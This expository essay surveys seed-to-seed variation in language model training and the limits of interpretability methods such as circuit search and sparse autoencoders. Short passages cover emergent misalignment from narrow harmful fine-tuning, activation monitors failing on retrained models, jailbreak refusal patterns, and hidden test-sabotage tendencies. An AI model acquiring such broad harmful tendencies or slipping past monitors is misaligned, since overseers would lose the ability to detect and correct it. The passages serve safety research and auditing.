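Developers usually compare models by their accuracy on benchmarks, and an average over several benchmarks can be very stable between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, improves a language model. As a control, some models had a 500-step warm-up on ordinary text instead. Apart from the little extra text, this amounts to starting the main training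 from different weights. The control warm-up changed the average score on ten benchmarks by −0.2 points at 500 million parameters, +0.4 at 1 billion and +0.2 at 3 billion. Each figure is an average over four mixtures of training text, so individual pairs of models may have differed more.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports much more variation. He writes that new starting weights or a new data order can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. He argues that many published comparisons between architectures at this scale are unreliable because the improvements they report are no larger than this variation.

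The two findings are compatible because averaging cancels much of the noise. If scores on each of ten benchmarks varied independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A developer who trains two models once each and compares them on one benchmark could easily mistake random variation for an improvement. The warm-up on brackets raised the ten-benchmark average by 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on model size, and a gain that small would be hard to detect on a single benchmark.

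Two runs with the same score can also give different answers. If both answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, each gets 300 wrong. They might fail on the same 300 questions, or on entirely different ones, in which case they would disagree on 600.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The variation can be far greater on inputs that differ from the training data. In 2020, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. Accuracy on ordinary test data ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers also tested the networks on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a network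 that only checks whether the same words appear in both would classify it as following. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

All 100 of those runs started from the same pretrained network. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, asked how much the pretraining run matters. This required many pretraining runs, so they used a small transformer and an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The training text consists of statements about the geometry of the cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identifies each city by a code number and never gives coordinates, so the network has to infer the cities' locations from the relations between them.

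The 278 pretrained networks differed only in starting weights and data order. Each was then fine-tuned on a new task, giving the angle between two line segments that each connected a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two groups.

A network needs only a correct map of each group to answer the fine-tuning questions. Suppose its map of the Americas is turned by 90° relative to its map of the rest of the world. Angles between two segments in the Americas are still right, but angles between a segment in the Americas and one in Europe are off by 90°. The mixed questions therefore test whether pretraining placed both groups on one map.

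All 278 networks finished pretraining with losses within 5% of each other, and after fine-tuning their median accuracy on new questions within a group was 0.89. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, with an answer counted as correct if it was within 10° of the true angle.

| Accuracy on mixed questions | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or higher | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
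| 0.205 or lower | 216 |

Yang and Park count any score up to 0.205 as a failure to generalize. Random guessing scores 0.06, always giving the most common angle scores 0.10, and networks that had never seen a statement connecting the two groups scored at most 0.20. By Yang and Park's standard, more than three-quarters of the runs behaved alike in failing to generalize. The sevenfold range is between the highest and lowest scores in a large sample.

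### How much of the difference comes from pretraining

To separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, Yang and Park fine-tuned some of the networks repeatedly with different seeds. If σ_b is the standard deviation between pretraining runs and σ_w is the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs of one pretrained network, the share of the variance due to pretraining is

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

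For seven networks with fourteen fine-tuning runs each, the share was 89.9%. But the researchers had chosen these seven to cover the whole range of outcomes, which makes σ_b larger than in a random sample. They therefore repeated the experiment with 43 randomly chosen networks and ten fine-tuning runs each. The standard deviations were 0.036 and 0.021, and the share was 73.6%, which is the better estimate of what a typical developer would find with this recipe.

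Pretraining loss only weakly predicted how well a network generalized. Networks with lower loss tended to generalize better (correlation −0.41), but the 27 with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 that scored at least 0.30. A random selection of 27 would include between one and two on average. The researchers also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the checkpoint where each first reached a common loss value, and accuracy on the mixed questions still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

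Neither the starting weights nor the data order alone accounted for a network's success. Yang and Park took ten seeds and trained a network on each of the 90 new pairings of one seed's starting weights with another's data order. The seed with the best original score averaged 0.15 when its starting weights were paired with other data orders, and 0.18 when its data order was paired with other starting weights. Across the ten seeds, the original score didn't predict either average. Each pairing was run only once, so individual results are uncertain, but nothing suggests that a developer could find good starting weights once and reuse them. This fits the evidence for riddled basins, where almost identical starting points can lead to different outcomes.

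### Copying a representation from another run

The evidence so far shows that something about the pretrained network affects how it generalizes. Yang and Park tested whether the network's internal map is the cause by changing the map directly.

They first gave networks the true map by adding a projection of each city's real coordinates to the residual stream whenever the city appeared, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they gave each city another city's coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct geometry and not from having an extra label for each city. These experiments used a separate version of the program with somewhat different tasks and settings, so the accuracies can't be compared with the results for the 278 runs. The networks also kept receiving the coordinates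 during the test, and without them accuracy fell to chance or below. The experiment shows that supplying a good map is enough to produce high accuracy, but it doesn't show how to make a network form one.

They then copied the map of a successful network into two unsuccessful ones. While the recipient continued its pretraining, they added a term to the loss that pulled its activations towards those of the successful network, the teacher:

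‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the list of activations after the fifth of the network's six layers, x is ordinary pretraining text, and θ stands for the weights. This term was kept during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27.

For comparison, training the recipients to imitate the teacher's outputs on the same text raised the share of tokens for which recipient and teacher had the same top prediction from 0.81 to 0.83 for one recipient and 0.84 for the other. The recipients' accuracy on the mixed questions was still only 0.07. So two networks can become more alike on ordinary text without becoming more alike in how they generalize after fine-tuning. This doesn't rule out transferring the map through outputs, because the imitation was imperfect and covered only one kind of text.

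The benefit also depended on protecting the copied map during fine-tuning. Without the extra term, one recipient reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, while the other stayed at 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently damages the map while fitting the new task, so the final behaviour depends on both the representation pretraining produced and how much of it survives.

Some failures came from the training data rather than the seed. Yang and Park also pretrained networks on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. None of 30 runs scored above 0.205, and fine-tuning on statements that connected the groups did not help in any of 25 further runs. Copying the map from a network pretrained on such statements raised accuracy to 0.32. A minority of runs on the original text learned a usable joint map, but every run without the connecting statements failed, so training more seeds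 would have been a poor way to make up for the missing data.

### Whether this happens in language models

Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, each of which has ten public pretraining runs. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then tested whether the models could name the country for people whose facts had appeared only separately in training. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.05. Across pretraining runs, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger one.

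Copying activations from a better run worked here too. The worst of the smaller models scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. Holding its activations near their own original values raised this to 0.256, and pulling them towards those of a better run (the teacher) raised it to 0.403. For the larger model, the researchers tried 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, strength and layer in the deepest part of the network. In 22 of them, every run with a teacher beat every run held near its own activations.

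They chose these settings after an earlier search at shallower layers and greater strengths had failed. That makes the result less impressive as a prediction, but 22 clear successes out of 24 are unlikely to be luck. More importantly, they fine-tuned each of the ten pretraining runs only once when measuring the range. Nobody has estimated what share of the variance comes from pretraining in these models, so the 73.6% figure applies only to the artificial world.

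Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that which prompts a model refuses depends more on its pretraining run than on its data. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between runs on the same data, and 0.779 between runs on different data.

### Recognizing a good run in advance

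In the artificial world, Yang and Park could improve a poor network by copying a better one, but they found no simple way to tell from a pretrained network whether it would need this. Biderman and colleagues, by contrast, rank predicting the result of a run as easier than intervening in it.

They tried several summaries of the representation, such as how many dimensions it uses and how easily a formula fitted to one group can read the coordinates of the other. None had a correlation with generalization stronger than 0.16, positive or negative. A more direct test worked better. They showed the pretrained network questions from the new task and checked how well a linear formula could extract the right answers from its activations. The 27 networks that did best on this test included seven of the 15 that later scored at least 0.30. Chance would give only one or two, but the test still missed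 the other eight.

The best predictions of whether a network would generalize came from the beginning of fine-tuning or from a modified version of it. After 4% of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy within the groups already tended to be higher in networks that would later generalize. The researchers also fine-tuned all the networks with a penalty on changes to their activations, so that a network with a poor map could not easily reshape it to fit the training questions. Accuracy within the groups then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and a network that generalizes scored higher than one that doesn't about 95% of the time. Computing this accuracy requires no mixed questions.

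### Predicting when induction heads form

Developers can use a simple rule to predict some internal events before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule that predicts when induction heads form. They detected these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. They measured the strength of this behaviour at checkpoints and defined the time of formation as the point when it began to rise sharply.

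The number of updates before this moment, U, depends on the batch size B, which is the number of sequences per update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens per sequence:

U = e^α · B^β · C^γ

Fitting this to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters gave α = 13.26, β = −0.37 and γ = −0.62. Adding the size of the model to the formula didn't improve it. For six settings, Aoyama and colleagues also trained models with three seeds each, which gave α = 13.54, β = −0.470 and γ = −0.589. With B = 128 and C = 1,024, the formula becomes

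U = e^13.54 × 128^−0.470 × 1,024^−0.589 ≈ 1,310

The models formed induction heads after about 970 updates, so the prediction is 35% too high. The next table shows the same formula's predictions for all six settings.

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 17,800 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 7,900 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,500 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,300 | 2,900 |
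| 128 | 1,024 | 1,310 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 680 | 810 |

The seed accounts for very little of the formula's error, since the standard deviation between seeds was only about 5% with B = 128 and C = 1,024. The formula overestimates how much larger batches help. It predicts that raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should nearly halve the number of updates, but the number fell by only about 16%. Aoyama and colleagues note that increasing the batch size beyond 128 helps little, probably because the gradient is already accurate enough. A formula that levels off at large batch sizes would probably predict better.

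The reported correlation between the predicted and observed times is 0.986 when they are measured in tokens instead of updates. This correlation is inflated because the number of tokens is U × B × C, so B and C appear in both the prediction and the observation. A fairer test is to fit the formula to four-fifths of the models and predict the number of updates for the rest. In that test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still good for a formula with three constants.

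The training text determines whether induction heads form. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they varied how often a token reappears in a sequence and how often the same token follows it as before. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens reappeared. When both rates were high, induction heads formed reliably, as long as each token's probability depended on the token before it.

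These predictions concern the formation of induction heads, which happens in nearly every run because they so often help predict ordinary text. The predictions don't identify which heads will become induction heads, which depends on the seed. The settings where induction heads formed earliest did not reach the lowest final loss.

### Predicting the side effects of fine-tuning

The effects of training are harder to predict when they extend to behaviour that the training examples don't cover. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Developers would like to know whether a model can fit such data without this broader change, and which answers the change will affect.

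In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules to look for alternative solutions. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better answers to general questions than the other. The largest such difference was small and shrank steadily as they evaluated more answers, as sampling noise would. They found no run that learned the financial advice equally well and stayed clearly better behaved elsewhere.

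This suggests that the average side effect is fairly predictable for this recipe. In most of the cases examined, misalignment also rose in a regular way as the training loss fell. But the search for alternatives covered one model and one data set, and every run started from the same weights. Changing the learning-rate schedule is a mild intervention, so the result doesn't rule out a better solution. A different pretraining run, or a loss that penalizes changes on unrelated questions, might lead to one.

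Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions would receive the most harmful answers. They recorded the model's activations for each question before fine-tuning and measured how strongly these activations pointed along 150 random directions. A linear model used these 150 numbers to predict each question's average answer score after fine-tuning. It explained 20 to 50% of the variance between questions.

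With an R² of 50%, the remaining error has a standard deviation of √0.5, or 71%, of the scores' original standard deviation. With an R² of 20%, it is 89%. The linear model uses activations from before fine-tuning, but the researchers needed the fine-tuned network's scores on some of the questions to fit it, so its predictions aren't made entirely in advance. A developer who wanted a warning before fine-tuning would need a formula that carries over from one fine-tuning run to another. The scores also depended on which narrow data set the model had learned from, so the original network alone doesn't determine them.

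The type of request also helps predict behaviour, without any such fitting. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one subject (medicine, finance or sports) and one task (giving advice, tutoring, criticizing or summarizing). The harm generally spread more to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. For example, a model that had learned to tutor badly in one subject was more likely to tutor badly in other subjects than to write bad summaries in the same subject.

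Another language model rated how much room each prompt leaves for an answer that is harmful but still makes sense. An open question about a risky investment leaves a lot of room, while a request to summarize a passage of mathematics leaves little. Prompts with higher ratings received more harmful answers after fine-tuning. Since the ratings used only the prompts, a developer could produce them before training. The ratings rank prompts by risk but don't give the probability that the model from a particular run will answer a given prompt harmfully.

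### Averages, single runs and rare behaviour

The average result of many training runs is easier to predict than the result of one particular run or a rare event. Developers can estimate the average by running a recipe several times, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. In Yang and Park's random sample, the standard deviation between pretraining runs was 0.036, so nine runs would estimate the recipe's average to within about 0.012. Few developers can afford nine pretraining runs of a large model, but they can often train smaller models and measure how the average changes with size.

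How well a single run can be predicted depends on how far it has gone. Before pretraining, a developer using the recipe of Yang and Park would know only that about 5% of runs reach an accuracy of 0.30 on the mixed questions. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one such run, the developer would have to pretrain about 54 networks. After pretraining, the developer can learn a lot from a single round of fine-tuning, because a second round from the same network usually gives a similar score. Some networks remain unpredictable, though. One mid-range network scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31 over fourteen fine-tuning runs, while the two worst networks never exceeded 0.10. Ootani's arithmetic experiments showed the same pattern at intermediate amounts of data.

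Being able to repeat a run exactly doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the tests that best identified good networks worked only on trained networks.

Rare behaviour is the hardest to predict, whether it is rare among runs or among the answers of one network. All 30 networks whose training data never put the two groups of cities together failed to generalize to mixed questions. The true success rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 10%, since an event with a 10% chance fails to appear in 30 attempts about 4% of the time. A developer who has trained five networks without seeing a particular fault has even weaker evidence that the sixth will be free of it.

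The same arithmetic applies to answers. Zhang and colleagues generated 50 or 100 answers to each question, which is enough to estimate an average score. But more than a third of samples of 100 will miss an answer that the model gives 1% of the time. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 requests, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a service that handles a million requests should expect it about ten times. These figures assume that the test requests resemble those users send. When they don't, the problem is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, which a larger test of the same kind won't reveal.

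## What the variation means for interpretability

Researchers look inside networks partly because behavioural tests can miss rare faults. Separate runs of the same training recipe can produce different internals, and several explanations can fit a single network even when every weight is known. Critics often object that neural networks have no unique internals, which conflates these two facts. Training with more seeds measures how much runs differ, but it can't show which explanation of one network is right.

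Three arguments about the limits of interpretability follow:

- Internals vary between runs, so an explanation of one model need not hold for the next.
- Several explanations of one network pass the same tests, so passing does not establish the true one.
- Nobody designed the internals, so some of them may have no short description.

### Explaining the network at hand

The internals of networks clearly vary between training runs at fine levels of description. For example, Biderman and colleagues cite Rivière and Trott (2025), who found that the attention heads that matter most for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word appear in different layers from seed to seed.

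Researchers can interpret a trained network without needing other training runs to produce the same internal configuration. If they think that unit 7 stores the type of an opening quotation mark, they can test the idea by changing unit 7 in that network, even if unit 12 stores this information in a network from another run. Every copy of a released model has the same weights, so an explanation of one copy holds for all of them.

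This reply doesn't help a developer who retrains the model and keeps the old explanation. A monitor that raises an alarm when activations point in a certain direction will probably fail on the retrained network. Even if that network uses the same algorithm, its representations differ from the old ones by a rotation. The reply also doesn't help a researcher who studies one network and then writes about language models in general.

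Variation can even be a reason to inspect each network. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which separate training runs produced networks with different high-level mechanisms, which then behaved differently in unusual cases. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the difference in advance, but examining each network might have.

### One small network with 45,543 explanations

In statistics, a model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters fits the data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

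Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three units each. An explanation of the network must identify which units and connections compute XOR, and which logical operation each unit performs. They tried two common ways of finding such an explanation.

One way starts from the circuit. They ran every possible part of the network with the rest deleted and kept the parts, or circuits, that always gave the right answer. For each unit in these circuits, they then looked for logical operations that matched its activations, counting activations above some threshold as true and the others as false. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

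The other way is to start from a formula for XOR and look for units that match its intermediate steps. Each match is tested by swapping in the units' values from another input, as in interchange intervention training, and checking that the output changes as the formula predicts. A search with only two candidate formulas found 159 matches that passed every swap, including some for each formula.

One circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how the extra readings arise. It has two units in each hidden layer and one output unit, and it can be read in 24 ways. Both first-layer units have their highest activation when neither input is true, a lower one when one is, and their lowest when both are. A logical operation has only two values, so the researcher has to choose a threshold that divides this range in two. One of the units can be read as "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 or as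 "neither" with a threshold of 0.321.

| True inputs | "Not both" | "Neither" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false |

XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. The circuit therefore makes sense if one first-layer unit means "not both" and the other means "neither". There are two ways to assign these meanings to the units, and each accounts for 12 of the 24 readings.

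The output unit's operation can also vary. In some readings, one second-layer unit, P, is true exactly when XOR is false, and the other, Q, is true exactly when XOR is true. The output must be false when only P is true, and true when only Q is. P and Q are never both true or both false, so the operation can assign either value to those two cases, and 2 × 2 = 4 operations fit: "not P", "Q", "Q and not P", and "Q or not P".

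The two kinds of freedom have different consequences. The choice between "not both" and "neither" is partly artificial, because the unit's activation distinguishes all three cases. We could cover both readings by saying that the activation falls as the number of true inputs rises. The two readings of the output unit, however, have different implications. If we change P and leave Q alone, the answer should flip under the reading "not P" but not under the reading "Q". An experiment could settle which is right, but matching activations on the four ordinary inputs can't.

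Swaps create combinations that ordinary inputs never produce, so they should rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on networks with two to five units per hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when they tested formulas with swaps, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for a formula, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

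These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit gives another valid circuit, so six harmless connections turn one circuit into 2⁶ = 64. The totals also depend on how much spare capacity a network has. When the researchers trained one network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations per operation fell as they added operations, up to four. A language model uses its units for far more tasks than these networks do, so one can't extrapolate the toy figures to it.

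Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. Those layers had at most three units each, so the search again covered only a tiny network, this time part of a larger one.

An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but predict the same motions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network predict the same result for every change an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. But the readings of the output unit differ on whether the output depends on P, and an engineer who wants to alter the answer by editing P needs to know whether it does.

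Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to also account for the parts it leaves out. The strict swaps that Gupta and colleagues used in training serve a similar purpose.

### Many circuits for one mechanism, and one circuit for two

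Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so researchers use search programs. One of them, ACDC, goes through a network's connections and removes those that barely affect the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined what it means when such a program returns different circuits.

The researchers gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. When a sequence such as A B C D is followed later by A B C, the model has to predict D. They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training text and added a mixed sample as a control. They ran three searches for each combination of model and token set, which produced 75 circuits.

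The models appear to copy rare and common words with much the same machinery, although the circuits differed between bands and those for rare tokens were larger. Connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not disrupt the copying. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits.

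If two connections carry the same signal, the search program can remove either one, and a small difference in the inputs can decide which. The network contains both connections, so the choice between them comes from the search.

The researchers checked whether their tests could detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In the six networks where direct experiments had confirmed separate components, the tests found differences in both the circuits and what they computed. This makes the result for Pythia informative, but the tests could easily miss an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and the study did not look for specialization inside individual components.

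It also exposed a lenient way of testing circuits. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search removed. This raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so a circuit can pass a test because of connections that its diagram leaves out.

The opposite mistake is to take one circuit for one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples from two tasks and searched for a single circuit. They scored circuits by

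faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part of the circuit disabled. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the disabled one and 3.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4.6/5 = 0.92.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they combined addition with a task about which object is in which box.

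| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither specialized circuit works for the other task, but the mixed circuit scores well on both. Among the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both specialized circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

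A circuit may also fail to carry over between versions of the same task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject of four tasks, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on related versions. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on the other version in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

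The seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 pairs are ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other as a special case. The number of connections two circuits shared was a poor predictor of whether they carried over. The median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits carried over and 0.45 when neither did, which fits the finding of Bayat Makou and colleagues that circuits can look different and do the same thing.

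Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by the connections that matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in every group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since a difference in connections may again come from duplicates.

### Retraining the tool on the same network

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, add another source of variation because they are themselves neural networks with random starting weights. Two autoencoders trained on the same network can therefore learn different features.

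In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features, according to the summary in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026). The language model was the same each time, so its training cannot explain the difference.

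The share depends heavily on the autoencoder's setup. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns each text into one list of numbers. They counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7.

| Features in the autoencoder | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
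| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

As the autoencoder grows, the number of features that match across seeds rises, but their share falls because the number of unmatched features rises faster. The largest autoencoder here could also use 64 features per text instead of 32, so size is not the only difference between the rows.

Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-70m, varying how many features could be active at once. They trained three at each setting and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other autoencoders. The share of stable features was 64.2% with 64 active features, 55.7% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. Most features at the 256 setting were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. The language model was the same throughout, so neither 64.2% nor 3.4% measures how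 consistently Pythia represents concepts.

Autoencoders whose features don't match may still have found the same things. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in another about 75% of the time. Most features almost always reappeared. A smaller group almost never did, but the features in that group tended to span the same region of activation space from seed to seed.

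A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one autoencoder has features along the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has them along (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The directions within each set are perpendicular, so both sets span the whole space. But the highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3, just below the usual threshold of 0.7, so no feature counts as shared.

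This kind of instability reflects the network as well as the autoencoder. If the activations in some region have no preferred axes, each autoencoder learns its own, and the region is a better unit of explanation than any single feature in it. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features usually respond to word fragments or punctuation, and that removing them affects the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

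Peng and colleagues give a reason to expect more agreement between better autoencoders. Suppose a network builds every representation exactly as a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, and that inputs use the directions in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that, under some technical conditions, any list of at most M directions that also builds every representation from at most K of them must be the same list. A shorter list would need at least 2K directions for some inputs.

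The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show that networks build their representations this way. The theorem predicts that common features should survive in larger autoencoders, and about 70% of the features found at a size of 4,096 had a match at every larger size up to 131,072. But some features disappear and return. At a size of 512, one feature responded to 88 to 99% of the words in each of three groups, those beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048, the nearest equivalent responded to only 24 to 39% of them, but at 131,072 a general "a" feature again responded to 93 to 98%. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use more features at once. A network may therefore represent deception, for example, even if an autoencoder has no feature for it.

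Researchers can also decompose the weights instead of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter language model into many simple pieces that add up to the original. The aim is that, for any input, as few pieces as possible matter and removing any selection of the others leaves the output nearly unchanged. A search program looks for the selection whose removal changes the output most, so that pieces whose effects cancel out can't be mistaken for unnecessary ones.

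This rules out explanations that would pass a less strict test. But the pieces are learned too, so the method needs the same check as an autoencoder, and Bushnaq and colleagues do this by comparing decompositions from different seeds. Agreement between seeds shows that the method is repeatable, but it could still make the same mistake every time.

Which differences belong to the tool and which to the network depends on what the researcher holds fixed:

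| Held fixed | Changed | Possible source of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Network, inputs and tool settings | Seed of the tool | The tool's choice among descriptions that fit about equally well |
| Network and inputs | Tool settings, such as the number of features | The tool |
| Network and tool settings | Inputs | Separate mechanisms, or the tool's choice among duplicates |
| Recipe, inputs and tool settings | Seed of the network | The network, the tool, or both |

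Training a new autoencoder on each of two networks creates the ambiguity in the last row. If two autoencoders trained on the same network agree on 64% of features, 60% agreement between autoencoders trained on different networks would be weak evidence that the networks differ. McCann's main test avoided this problem by applying one autoencoder to both runs after a rotation.

### Whether a short description has to exist

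Besides the problem of too many explanations, there may be parts of a network for which no explanation is much simpler than the weights themselves. The introduction to *Understanding AI from the Inside* states the premise behind this worry: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Programmers usually write code in parts that have a purpose, but nobody wrote a trained network this way.

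A network can have a short description even if nobody designed it. For example, a few lines of trigonometry describe the clock and pizza algorithms that networks have learned for modular addition. Without a designer, there is one less reason to expect a short description, but training may provide another by favouring simple solutions.

Counting descriptions doesn't settle the matter either. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a million zeros and ones have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short descriptions. But this would apply to a trained network only if training picked weights at random, and Belrose and Pope identified that assumption as the mistake in other counting arguments.

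A network that has memorized a lot of random data has no short complete description. Suppose it has learned a million random seven-digit phone numbers. Each takes about 23 bits, so a complete description of the network needs at least 2.9 megabytes for the numbers alone. A short description of how the network looks up a number could still exist, and it would be enough if we want to know how retrieval works rather than which numbers the network contains.

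Researchers don't need a complete description of a model to explain a particular behaviour, because they only have to understand the parts that produced it. But they do need one to rule something out, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage tests, because the tendency could be in a part that nobody has described.

The usual methods also rely on assumptions of simplicity. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers in mechanistic interpretability assume that a simpler algorithm explains a network's behaviour and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. They cite evidence that engineers can remove many weights without losing much performance, but the remaining network is not necessarily simpler, as Zhang found with a pruned image classifier. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise assume that a network uses different parts for different inputs, and say that otherwise there would be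 no separable parts to find.

Their results give the assumption some support. Many of the pieces they found have recognizable roles, and they used what they had learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. However, the model was small, and finding many readable pieces doesn't show that every piece is readable. A network can also produce perfect outputs with disordered internals, as the fractured network that draws a skull does. How much of a large model has a short description remains an empirical question, and the answer may differ between behaviours.

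### What an auditor can claim

Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that seems to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The amount of evidence the auditor needs depends on whether the claim is about this model, the next model trained with the same recipe, or models trained with that recipe in general.

The auditor can claim that the circuit contributes to refusals in the model itself on a stated range of requests. Disabling the circuit should reduce refusals, and keeping only its connections should preserve them. The auditor should repeat the search with other seeds and other samples of requests, and rely mainly on connections that appear repeatedly. If two explanations pass every test, the auditor should next run an experiment for which they predict different results, such as changing P while leaving Q alone.

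The auditor also needs a control and a prediction. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders give plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights, so a feature that makes sense is weak evidence by itself. They recommend testing an explanation on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but the shortcuts that could imitate it should fail. For the refusal circuit, the auditor might remove the alarming words from dangerous requests and add them to harmless ones.

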